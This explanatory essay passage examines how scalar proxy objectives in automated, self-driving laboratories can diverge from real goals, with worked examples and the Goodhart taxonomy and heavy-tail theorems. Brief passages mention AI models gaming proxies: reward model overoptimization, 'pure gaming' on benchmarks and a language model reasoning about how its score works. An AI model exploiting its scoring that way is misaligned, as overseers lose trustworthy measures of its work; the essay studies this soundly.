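# Scalar proxy objectives and Goodhart effects in automated experimental optimization

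## How a closed experimental loop reduces a goal to one number

Automated experimental optimization uses an algorithm to choose laboratory experiments, with the aim of raising or lowering a single measured number called the scalar objective. Chemists use it to raise the yield of a reaction, and materials scientists use it to find films that conduct better or glow more brightly. The scalar objective is seldom the researchers' actual goal, such as a catalyst that lasts or a drug that works in patients. It is a proxy, which is something quicker to measure that stands in for the goal. A hard search for high proxy values may pick out the very candidates for which the proxy and the goal disagree. A Goodhart effect occurs when selecting on the proxy weakens or reverses its link to the goal.

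*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the modern form of such laboratories to Eve, a robot King helped build for early-stage drug discovery, which used earlier results to decide what to test next. These laboratories are now usually called self-driving laboratories. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues, 2023) defines a self-driving laboratory as a system that uses automation and AI to select and run each successive experiment without human intervention. The paper distinguishes this from high-throughput experimentation, where machines also work fast but people often choose the experiments in advance.

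In the broad sense, an experimental loop is closed when an algorithm uses the result of each experiment to choose the next, even if a person moves the samples. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, reserve the term for systems that need no human action at all. The broad sense is more useful for studying proxies because the algorithm selects on the same number whoever moves the samples.

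In each turn of the loop, an algorithm proposes a recipe, and equipment makes the sample and measures it. Software turns the readings into a score, and the algorithm updates its record before it proposes again. The review *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* describes a robotic platform named Ada that worked on a material for solar cells. Ada mixed inks, spun them into thin films and heated the films. It then photographed each film, recorded how it absorbed light and measured its electrical conductance. A calculation reduced these readings to one figure, a "pseudomobility" that served as a proxy for how easily charge moves through the material, and the optimizer used that figure to pick the next recipe.

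### Choosing the next experiment

Most of these optimizers use Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses the model's predictions and uncertainty to pick the next experiment. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the method as suited to problems where each evaluation takes a lot of time or money, the function has no known formula, and a measurement gives the function's value at one point but not the direction in which it increases. The procedure starts with a set of initial experiments, often random ones, then alternates between fitting the model and measuring the most promising point until the budget runs out.

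The statistical model, called the surrogate model, is usually a Gaussian process. For each untried recipe x, it gives a bell curve of plausible results with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The model assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so σ(x) is small near measured recipes and grows with distance from them.

A second formula, the acquisition function, converts each bell curve into a figure for how worthwhile the experiment would be. The commonest is expected improvement. Write f(x) for the measured result of recipe x and f* for the best result so far. If the new result beats f*, the improvement is f(x) − f*; if it does not, the improvement is zero. Expected improvement is the average of this quantity over the bell curve. *Joint Parameter and State-Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives the exact solution, which in simpler notation is

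EI(x) = σ(x) [φ(z) + z Φ(z)], with z = (μ(x) − f*) / σ(x).

Here z is the predicted gain over the best result, measured in standard deviations. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of its area to the left of z.

Suppose the experiments test catalysts, scored by the electric current they pass, and the best so far passes 10 milliamperes per square centimeter. Recipe A closely resembles that one, with a predicted mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Recipe B is unlike any tested so far, with a predicted mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. For A, z is 1 and the expected improvement is 0.54. For B, z is −0.33 and the expected improvement is 0.76. The algorithm selects B, even though its predicted mean is below the current best, because B has the better chance of a large gain.

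The uncertainty σ covers only f, the measured number, and no term in the formula represents the distance between f and the goal. As results accumulate, σ shrinks around the best recipes and the model predicts the proxy more accurately, however well or poorly the proxy matches the goal.

The method needs a scalar objective because the formula calculates improvement by subtraction, and the optimizer must compare two results to find the larger. Laboratory instruments rarely produce single numbers. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the curves, images and time series that such laboratories produce. Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design*, say that Bayesian optimization is of little use unless observations are converted to a finite objective. They wanted to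 understand a range of samples, not maximize a property, but they still built a scalar score. The score is high where the data change sharply between neighboring samples, and in simulations, using it to choose measurements mapped the boundaries between phases about ten times better than an even grid did. They warn that in noisy data the score could also be high where only the noise changes.

When researchers care about several quantities, the simplest way to reduce them to one number is scalarization, for instance with a weighted sum. Take two invented catalysts. A passes 12 milliamperes and lasts 500 hours, while B passes 9 and lasts 3,000. If each milliampere earns one point and each thousand hours of life earns w points, A scores 12 + 0.5w and B scores 9 + 3w. B wins if w is above 1.2 and A wins if it is below, so whoever sets the weight decides the winner before the first experiment.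 *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) offers a richer rule for choosing experiments, which adds expected usefulness to information gained and subtracts cost and risk. This rule is also a weighted sum, and someone has to choose its three weights.

The alternative is to postpone the choice. C can be dropped because it is worse than B on both objectives, but choosing between A and B means doing better on one objective and worse on the other. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of candidates for which no objective can improve without another getting worse. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ada later used this approach on palladium films, trading conductivity against the temperature needed to make the film. A Pareto front retains more information about the goal than a single score does, but it includes only the quantities that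 somebody decided to measure.

### From cheap hydrogen to a current reading

A hypothetical campaign shows how much the number can differ from the goal behind it. A team wants a supply of cheap hydrogen that lasts for years. It uses an electrolyzer, which makes hydrogen by passing current through water. The U.S. Department of Energy's targets for one common type are hydrogen at $2 a kilogram by 2026 and $1 by 2031, from a stack of cells that runs for 80,000 hours, or about nine years without a break.

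A team that wants a cheap supply of hydrogen for years can't give that goal directly to an optimizer, so it looks for something narrower to measure. Cheap hydrogen needs an efficient cell, and an efficient cell needs a good catalyst on the electrode where hydrogen forms. A good catalyst passes a high current at a given voltage. A robot can therefore mix four metals in varying proportions, deposit a film on a small disc, heat it, dip it in an alkaline solution and apply a fixed voltage. It reads the current after 20 seconds, when the initial surge has mostly died away. Software subtracts a background and divides by the area of the disc. The result is a single number, such as 10.3, which the computer uses in place of the original goal.

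This process loses information about the goal at four points: it leaves out some quantities, uses a stand-in measurement, tests under conditions unlike those of use, and relies on an instrument and its data processing.

The score leaves out the price of the metals, whether a factory could coat square meters of electrode with the film, and how long the film lasts. A 20-second reading could hardly include lifetime. The Department of Energy's 2026 target allows a cell to lose 2.3 millivolts per thousand hours, which is about 13 billionths of a volt in 20 seconds, and a film that degraded ten times faster would look the same over that time.

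Current is only a proxy even for the property the team does want to capture. Some of the electrons that raise the score may react with the film's own oxides or with oxygen dissolved in the liquid instead of producing hydrogen.

The test conditions are also mild. The disc sits in fresh solution at room temperature and passes around 10 milliamperes per square centimeter, whereas the Department of Energy's target for a working stack is a hundred times that. Volk and Abolhasani also note that many processes developed in microscale equipment are difficult to scale up.

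The measurement can also introduce errors. If a film spreads slightly beyond the edge of its disc, its true area is larger than the value in the software, and dividing by that value inflates the result. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that a change in signal can come from the specimen, drift in the apparatus or a measurement artifact, and that telling these apart takes extra work. They add that a single score mixes up different kinds of failure. In the hydrogen campaign, a poor recipe and a good recipe whose film peeled off would both score low, and the surrogate model would learn to avoid both.

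Repeating each measurement and averaging the results would reduce random scatter, but it would not correct for a missing quantity, a wrongly counted electron, a test that is too mild or a wrong area, because these shift the average itself.

### Why the number is quick to measure

The team's choices in this example follow from the limited number of experiments it can run, not from carelessness. Frazier puts the usual limit for Bayesian optimization at a few hundred evaluations, and many campaigns are smaller. Adesiji and colleagues describe one campaign of 30 experiments on gold nanoparticles and another that could test fewer than 100 processing conditions for solar-cell films. They find that the optimizer's advantage over random sampling peaks at roughly 10 to 20 experiments for each adjustable setting. The invented campaign has four settings (three free proportions and a temperature), which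 suggests 40 to 80 experiments.

A campaign that makes and tests 60 films in sequence takes 15 hours if each film needs a quarter of an hour. If each film had to run for 1,000 hours, still a small fraction of an electrolyzer stack's life, the campaign would take almost seven years. Testing all 60 in parallel would take six weeks, but the algorithm would have to choose every recipe before any results were available, so there would be no loop. In slides from 2022, a U.S. Department of Energy research consortium set the aim of evaluating electrolyzer durability in weeks or months instead of years. Achieving this would be a large gain for the industry, but durability tests would still be too slow for most closed loops.

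Cost and automation also encourage the use of proxy measurements. Volk and Abolhasani call throughput the most common bottleneck in building up dense data, and in one of their own systems the reactions alone limited equipment capable of 1,200 measurements an hour to about 100. A test that needs a technician or an instrument in another room interrupts the automatic cycle. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, propose predicting costly high-resolution measurements from cheap low-resolution ones and choosing between the two according to the predicted uncertainty. This saves money by adding another proxy to the loop, though the expensive measurement can correct it.

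*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) argues more generally that a loop built to run repeatedly with little coordination favors signals that are easy to compute and compare, which reduces several aims to one. The paper does not measure this effect in laboratories. Adesiji and colleagues tabulate 33 benchmark results that offer slight support for the claim. Seven come from new physical experiments, and only one of those seven has any kind of durability as its objective, namely how well films withstand light and heat. Battery cycle life appears three times, always in replays of old data or in simulation. But benchmarking studies have their own reasons to prefer quick measurements, so the count is weak evidence of how often working laboratories neglect durability.

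### Whether a measurement can be its own judge

There are good reasons to think physical loops are safer than this makes them sound. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that carry out research, many of which grade their work with another language model or a learned score. In a self-driving laboratory that optimizes a material, by contrast, the survey describes the objective as "itself the oracle", meaning the source of the right answer. If the model predicts a conductive film and the film does not conduct, the instrument reading shows that the prediction was wrong, and the loop drops the candidate. King makes a related point when he calls nature honest, in that the physical world is not trying to deceive the experimenter.

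Both points hold for errors of prediction, but not for errors in choosing what to measure. If a surrogate model is overoptimistic, the real sample measured in each round corrects it. In the hydrogen campaign, however, the film that spread past its disc does pass the current that the instrument records, so there is no false prediction to correct. A result can also mislead without anyone intending to deceive, because the optimizer searches for high readings and keeps whatever produces them.

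Ding and colleagues concede that the loop cannot justify the step from the measured proxy to the property of scientific interest, or any conclusion about conditions beyond the range searched. They add that a failure no instrument in the loop can detect stays invisible however autonomous the platform is. They describe the first two limits as "narrow but real". "Narrow" fits a campaign whose goal is a conductive film and whose instrument measures conductivity, but not one that measures current for 20 seconds to choose a catalyst for 80,000 hours. The harm from this wider gap depends on whether the films with the highest early current also last, and the loop collects no data on that, however many rounds it runs.

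## What counts as a Goodhart effect

The term "Goodhart effect" applies only when selection weakens the link between a proxy and a goal, however wide the gap between them. The term began in economics as a joke.

### Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's

Charles Goodhart advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985. Around 1970 he found a stable relationship in British data between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, since it meant the Bank could rely on interest rates instead. For broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart attributes much of this to the banks, which were now free to compete and drew in deposits by paying higher interest, while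 critics blamed loose monetary policy.

A narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not preferred, remained predictable. Goodhart saw that in most developed countries, too, the measure that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He summarized this in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, writing that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

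Most people know Goodhart's law from a later version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the audit of British universities, drawing on a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. One of her examples is the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less useful for identifying able students the more everyone expects students to get one.

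McIntyre (2000) rightly describes Strathern's version as more succinct and more general than Goodhart's, but it is also harder to check. Goodhart's version is about a relationship between two quantities, so a laboratory can measure both and see whether the relationship still holds. Strathern's is about the quality of one measure, and it drops the "tend to", so it allows no exceptions. The word "becomes" also doesn't fit a closed loop, where the proxy is the target from the first experiment.

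McIntyre also compares the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, on the grounds that measuring a system usually disturbs it. The comparison fits universities, which react to an audit, better than it fits films. A robot could measure a film's current a hundred times without affecting how well current predicts lifetime, but the prediction becomes less reliable when somebody uses current to choose films.

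### Four ways the link can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It sorts these effects by mechanism into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types.

A regressional effect comes from noise in the proxy. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, picking the highest proxy value selects for both a high goal value and a large positive error. Suppose a robot measures the brightness of 200 dyes once each. The dye with the top reading is probably bright, but error probably also raised its reading, so a second reading is likely to be lower. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

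An extremal effect occurs when selection pushes the search into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Suppose that thicker coatings have always protected steel for longer, so a robot maximizes thickness. But coatings thicker than half a millimeter crack as they dry, and the thickest protect worst. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. They also describe a milder version, in which the relationship was always curved but looked straight over the tested range.

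A causal Goodhart effect occurs when an intervention raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In a laboratory, a team growing bacteria that make an enzyme might use the cloudiness of the broth as its proxy, because more cells make the broth cloudier and also make more enzyme. If the algorithm can adjust the salts, it may find a mixture that forms a chalky solid, which makes the broth very cloudy without increasing the amount of enzyme.

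An adversarial effect requires another agent with its own goals. Suppose a laboratory buys pigment from whichever supplier's sample scores highest in a quick color test. One supplier learns about the test and adds a cheap dye that raises the score but fades within a week.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that these mechanisms often occur together. They reserve the causal kind for interventions, whereas regressional and extremal effects need only selection among things that already exist. A closed loop both selects and intervenes, because it chooses a recipe and then makes it. If the chalky solid formed only at salt levels far above any the team had used before, the cloudy broth would be an extremal effect as well as a causal one.

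Demski and Garrabrant suggest, without giving data, that the kinds tend to appear in a rough order as optimization increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A laboratory loop could easily depart from this order, for example by trying the chalky salt mixture in its tenth experiment. They also warn, more usefully, that extremal effects may not show up in a weak search and can then make a stronger one fail sharply.

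*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional effects don't belong on the list. Its example is the stock one of picking basketball players by height. Height is an imperfect guide to ability, but if seven-footers are on average better than six-footers, it is as good a guide at the top of the range as anywhere else. The post would reserve the term for failures beyond the inevitable error of any imperfect correlation. This seems right for practical purposes, though noise can still do real damage when the candidates are nearly equal.

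### A working test

In a laboratory, a Goodhart effect occurs when the proxy rises under selection, the goal stalls or falls, and the selection causes this divergence.

Suppose the team in the hydrogen campaign saves the best film from each of four rounds and later runs all four for 1,000 hours. The films' early currents were 6, 8, 10 and 12 milliamperes per square centimeter, and after 1,000 hours they are 4, 5, 5 and 2. The proxy, early current, rose every round, but the goal, current after 1,000 hours, stalled in the third round and fell in the fourth.

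Establishing the cause takes more work. Dirt may have got into the solution during the last rounds, which the team can rule out by remaking the first film and running it beside the last one. The team can also run films from random recipes. If a higher early current goes with a higher late current in those films, the link existed before the algorithm began selecting. Goodhart's evidence involved a similar comparison, since the measure the Bank had chosen broke down while another measure in the same economy held steady.

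The test uses the level of the goal because correlation can mislead. Any group of top scorers covers a narrow range of the proxy, and correlation is usually lower within a narrow range even when the underlying relationship is unchanged. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes loss of correlation from failure to improve the goal. In its "benign" case, the correlation fades among the top scorers but the goal keeps rising. In the "weak" case the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the "strong" case it sinks to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes further optimization as useless in the weak case and harmful in the strong one. A benign case arguably fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, since the correlation collapses. It does not meet the working test,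 and a team whose catalysts keep lasting longer has little reason to worry about the lost correlation.

Ordinary measurement error exists whether or not anyone selects on the readings. The best of 60 noisy readings will usually be too high, but the film behind it is probably still better than average. Selection has then improved the goal, though by less than the reading implied, so this is not a Goodhart effect. It becomes one when only noise is left to select on. Suppose every film truly passes 10 milliamperes and the readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of 10 readings will average about 10.8 and the best of 60 about 11.2, but the extra 50 experiments will not have found a better film.

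A search stuck at a local optimum differs from a Goodhart effect in that the proxy itself stops rising. The algorithm keeps refining a decent recipe while a better one lies elsewhere, so a broader search would help. Under a Goodhart effect, a broader search using the same proxy may make the result worse.

The goal can also stall because the search space contains nothing better. If no mixture of the four metals lasts beyond 500 hours, even a search using a perfect measure of lifetime would level off there. The team can check by testing some of the films that scored badly. If one of them outlasts the winner, the proxy led the search away from a better film.

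If a team wanted a high current, got it, and then decided to avoid nickel, its goal changed and the old proxy didn't fail. The fair comparison is with the goal the team held during the search, including requirements too obvious to write down. This is hard to judge in hindsight because people often notice a requirement only when the winning candidate violates it. One test is whether the team would have rejected the film on the first day if it had known everything about it. For example, it would have rejected a catalyst that dissolves within an hour.

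There is also no Goodhart effect when a team knows that fast catalysts wear out and picks one anyway because replacements are cheap, since the team gave up lifetime for something it valued more. But if the catalyst fails much sooner than the team allowed for, the unexpected part of the loss may still count as a Goodhart effect.

### Hard cases

Suppose a team picks films by how shiny they look, though shininess was never related to lifetime. Shininess rises and lifetime stays flat, so the campaign meets the first two conditions. It fails the third because the team chose a bad proxy, and selection cannot weaken a link that never existed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise start from a measure that correlates with the goal before optimization. In practice, a team may not know whether its proxy ever correlated with the goal. It may have borrowed the proxy from work on an older family of materials,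 and the link may never have existed in the new one. Measuring the goal on the random recipes that begin many campaigns could settle this.

A proxy can also remain useful throughout an optimization even if every reading is wrong. If the software uses too small an area for every disc, each current comes out 20% too high, but the ranking is correct and the software still selects the best film. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the label "no Goodhart" for a proxy that stays informative while the goal rises to its maximum. Demonstrating a Goodhart effect therefore requires showing that a fault in the readings changed which samples were selected, and that the goal suffered as a result.

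The case still counts as a Goodhart effect if a chemist with the same sixty films and the same readings would have picked the same dud, because the cause is selection on the proxy, whoever does the selecting. But the case would not show that automation made anything worse. That would take a comparison between the loop and people working toward the same number. The comparison should include the choice of which films to make as well as the ranking of finished films, because an algorithm may try recipes that a chemist's habits would have excluded, and some of the strangest failures may be among them. A chemist who handles the films might also notice one peeling.

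The last case is a campaign that stops before its proxy fails. Suppose one campaign ends after 40 films with lifetime still rising, while in a longer campaign on the same equipment lifetime falls after film 90. Only the longer campaign had a Goodhart effect. The shorter one used a proxy that would have failed under more selection pressure, and its good result doesn't show what happens beyond film 40. Stopping early can be sound policy, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that it may be critical when the error in the measure is prone to extreme values. But a team with no data on the goal cannot tell where to stop. Since many campaigns run to fewer than a hundred experiments, some proxies with a good record may never have been used in a search long enough to make them fail.

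### Whether a film can be an adversary

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial Goodhart effect requires an agent with different goals. Neither a metal film nor a Gaussian process, which fits curves to past results, has goals. On this reading, adversarial Goodhart effects occur in a laboratory only if a supplier or colleague cheats.

The history of the idea supports that answer. British banks changed their behavior when the rules changed. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, an article on recommender systems and EU law, attributes the effect in general to people changing their behavior in response to the use of a measure. In AI research, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies "adversarial" only where the trained model actively manipulates the proxy. The paper sets the category aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate the proxy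 in this way, and a Gaussian process is far weaker than those models.

Demski and Garrabrant give a reason for the opposite answer. They argue that a search through a large and rich enough space is bound to meet some elements that implement adversarial strategies, even if nobody put them there. By "rich" they mean able to contain agents, as a space of computer programs can and a space of four-metal mixtures can't. Living cells come closer, because variants that survive screening multiply whether or not they make more of the product. One could also call an optimizer adversarial because of its results, since one that keeps whatever gives a high reading may find an instrument's flaws about as reliably as someone trying to cheat.

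The narrower answer is more useful in a laboratory because the remedies differ. Keeping a color test secret might stop a supplier from gaming it, but secrecy makes no difference to a film. The stricter definition also loses little. In a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim concedes that the adversarial kind was less clear than the others. He argues that failures involving several agents are the single-agent kinds, caused by clashing goals or poor coordination. The chalky broth is a causal effect, and calling it adversarial wouldn't help explain it. The question is harder when a language model chooses the experiments, since it may be able to reason about how its score works.

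### Grading the evidence

Few published campaigns include everything the working test asks for. The evidence that does exist falls into three grades:

- Measured divergence: the researchers who ran the search measured both the proxy and the goal on samples it selected, and saw the two part.
- Divergence found afterwards by others: a separate group tested the winners or reanalyzed the data, and found that the goal had not followed the proxy.
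- Warning only: somebody argued that the proxy might fail but did not measure whether it had.

Evidence from measured divergence is strongest when the researchers also tested samples that the search passed over, because those show whether the proxy tracked the goal beforehand. A later finding by others is independent, but it often covers only the selected sample, which makes it hard to tell when the proxy stopped tracking the goal or whether selection was the cause. A warning, even from someone who knows the instrument well, can be a good reason to run a test, but it is not evidence of how often the failure happens.

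Cases also differ in whether the optimizer was an algorithm or a group of people, which may be a whole research field. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors, and laboratories that race to publish the highest efficiency fit that description. A human case can show that a proxy fails when people optimize for it, and a closed loop set up to raise the same number would have the same weakness, but the case cannot show that any loop has exploited it. In mixed cases, where an algorithm ranks thousands of candidates and people choose from the top twenty, the algorithm has done most of the selecting.

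The most convincing evidence would be a measured divergence between the proxy and the true objective in a closed loop. It is also the hardest to collect, because the team has to run the slow test it adopted the proxy to avoid, and run it on samples that scored badly on the proxy as well as those that scored well. A shortage of such cases is therefore only weak evidence that Goodhart effects are rare in closed loops.

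## The arithmetic of selecting on an imperfect measure

How much harm selection does depends on the kind of error that separates the proxy from the goal. With some kinds, a harder search still finds better candidates, though they are less good than they look. With other kinds it finds worse ones. A simple model helps to tell these apart:

M = V + E

M is a candidate's measured score, V is its true value for the goal, and E is the error that makes the two differ.

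### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors follow an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². Then s is the size of a typical error relative to the typical difference between candidates.

Suppose a film reads m. If its true value is v, its error must be m − v, and the likelihood of that combination is proportional to

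exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(m − v)²/(2s²)).

As a function of v, this is another bell curve. It peaks where v = (m − v)/s², and solving for v gives the average true value of all films that read m:

E[V | M = m] = m/(1 + s²).

E[ ] denotes an average, not the error. If s = 1, errors are as large as the real differences between films, and a film's true value is on average half its measured value. The table shows what happens to the top-scoring film as a team tests more random candidates.

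| Candidates tested | Best reading | True value of that candidate | True value of the winner if there were no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a measured value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. As the number of candidates grows, the gap between the two values widens, but the selected candidate's true value also rises. This case therefore doesn't meet the working test for a Goodhart effect, although Manheim and Garrabrant would call it regressional Goodhart.

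*Photons = Tokens* (2026) does a similar calculation for AI benchmarks. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value, a share ρ² of the winner's gain is real and the rest is noise, which the paper calls "pure gaming". The paper emphasizes that the noise part grows without bound, but in this model the real part does too, and their ratio stays fixed.

The correlation among the top scorers fades, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it fades very slowly when the errors follow a bell curve. By their rule of thumb, if errors are a quarter as large as the real differences, the correlation holds up until the selection is stricter than about one candidate in 3,000.

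### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the gap between the selected option's estimated value and its true value the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). In the paper's simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0, and their estimates scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average.

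The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to be chosen for its true value, but it shrinks more slowly than the paper first reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the original figures to a mistake in their simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as originally reported.

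Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most. A review cited in *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes a set of experiments in which groups of three or four bidders made some profit and groups of six or seven lost money, which fits a bias that grows with the number of competing estimates. The review also covers the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. This example is weaker because the winners may have had better information.

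The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse can arise even when the choice is good, because the error is in the estimate of what the choice will deliver. In the bell-curve model, if every film has the same s, the top scorer is still the best bet.

Adesiji and colleagues define a campaign's progress by the best value observed so far, as do many benchmarks. Comparing a closed loop with an equally long random search removes some of the bias from selecting on noisy readings, since both results are the highest of the same number of readings. But a long campaign will tend to report a higher best reading than a short one even if its films are no better. And if s = 1, another laboratory that remakes the winner of a 100-film campaign should expect about half the published score. It might conclude that the result failed to replicate, when the only problem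 was that the first team published the reading it had used to select the film.

### Errors with heavy tails

Assuming that errors follow a bell curve is optimistic, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Laboratory errors could plausibly have heavy tails. For example, if software divides a current by the mass of a catalyst, and some samples weigh almost nothing, small weighing errors will occasionally produce enormous scores.

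*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that grew into a paper, explains why the tails of the value and error distributions matter. A very high score can come from a high true value, a large error or some of each, and the top scores will mostly come from whichever combination is most likely. If value and error both follow a standard normal distribution, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times likelier to come from 3 of each than from 6 of one and 0 of the other. The post contrasts this with a heavy-tailed distribution proportional to exp(−√|x|), where a score of 100 is about 60 times likelier to come from 100 of one and 0 of the other than from 50 of each. The top score then comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, and if errors have the heavier tail, it nearly always comes from error.

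In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results for measurement errors that are independent of the true value. If the errors have heavy tails, sufficiently heavier than those of the true values, the average true value of items measured above a threshold falls back to the population average as the threshold rises. If the tail of the errors is lighter than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, the selected items' average true value rises without limit.

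"Catastrophic" is a strong word for doing no better than a random choice, as a reader of the blog post objected. With independent errors, selection can't do worse than that on average, since a higher true value never lowers a film's chance of clearing the threshold. But strong selection can still leave a team worse off than milder selection would have.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out examples in which the goal has an upper limit. If the goal ranges from 0 to 1 and the errors are exponentially distributed and only inflate the score, films that score above 1 have the same average true value however far above 1 they score. That average is 0.90 when the mean error is 0.1. When the mean error is 1, it is 0.58, hardly better than the 0.50 average for randomly chosen films.

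If the errors instead follow a power law, with a density that falls as x^−3.5 from a minimum of 0.05, they average about 0.08, slightly less than in the milder exponential case. Films that read 1.05 are worth 0.97 on average, but those that read 2 are worth 0.69 and those that read 10 are worth 0.53. A reading of 10 requires an error of 9 if the film is worth 1 and an error of 10 if it is worth 0. The smaller error is only about 1.4 times as likely, so the reading provides little information about the film.

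These results match the three cases introduced earlier. The goal keeps rising when its tail is heavier than the error's, which is the benign case. The exponential plateau is the weak case, and the power-law decline is the strong one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) notes that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions, though the pattern across them suggests that the outcome depends largely on the relative thickness of the tails.

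The sign convention for the error varies between papers, so it is worth checking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define the discrepancy as the measure minus the goal, and Kwa and colleagues define their error the same way, but other work defines it as the goal minus the measure. An error that inflates the score is positive under the first convention and negative under the second, so a theorem about "the right tail" can refer to overestimates in one paper and underestimates in another.

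### When the error depends on the true value

All of this assumes that a film's error has nothing to do with how good the film is. Kwa and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise. Films with true values between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other films have no error. It sounds like an improvement to measure the best films perfectly, but an excellent film worth 2.5 now reads exactly 2.5, and a mediocre film with a lucky error beats it. Films that read above 6 are worth about 0.4 on average, compared with about 1.3 if every film had the larger error. Raising the threshold further never brings the average much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It works out as 1, because mediocre films near the top of their range need the smallest errors, but the gain still stalls.)

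Selection can do harm if the worst candidates have the most extreme errors. A film that is flaking off its disc, for example, might give almost any reading. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the error has its heaviest tail at the worst values of the goal, the expected value of the goal can fall without limit as selection increases. This can happen even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal, so a team that checked only the average and scatter of its errors would miss the problem.

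It is hard to know how far these theorems apply to laboratories, because they describe the limit of extreme selection and a campaign may stop long before that. In the power-law example, only about one random film in 4,000 would read above 2. For language models, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that picking the best of n outputs avoids the severe form of the catastrophe for a class of heavy-tailed scores that excludes power laws. Picking the best of n films is similar.

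El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a much stricter rule of thumb, that selecting the top 1% safely needs a correlation of 0.99995 between the measure and the goal, which hardly any assay could meet. The rule comes from cases with thick tails, though. In the bell-curve table, a correlation of 0.71 was enough for the true value to keep rising.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal. A laboratory, by contrast, can usually measure its true goal, such as lifetime or efficacy, if it is willing to wait. But 60 slow tests would probably not reveal an error that affects one film in 4,000.

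### A trade-off with no measurement error

A more basic objection to the model is that proxies often fail because their relationship to the goal changes, not because something like noise is added. A reader raised this in response to the blog post, and one author agreed that such failures are probably more important overall. The simplest example is a trade-off, where a change that raises the proxy also damages something else.

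Consider a catalyst with initial rate a, which it keeps up until it dies. Faster catalysts die sooner, with a lifetime proportional to exp(−a/2). The proxy is the initial rate, and the goal is the total output over the catalyst's life:

output = a · exp(−a/2).

The slope of this curve is (1 − a/2) · exp(−a/2), which is positive when a is below 2 and negative when it is above, so output peaks at a = 2. Doubling the proxy from its value at the peak, to a = 4, reduces output by 26%, and tripling it, to a = 6, reduces output by 59%.

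The instrument in this example measures a without error, so a catalyst with a reading of 6 is three times as fast as one with a reading of 2. A pilot study would also have shown no problem if all its catalysts had rates below 2, because in that range a faster catalyst always produces more in total. The durability data would show how closely real catalysts follow such a curve, but the shape requires only a benefit that grows steadily and a loss that compounds.

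### How hard a campaign selects

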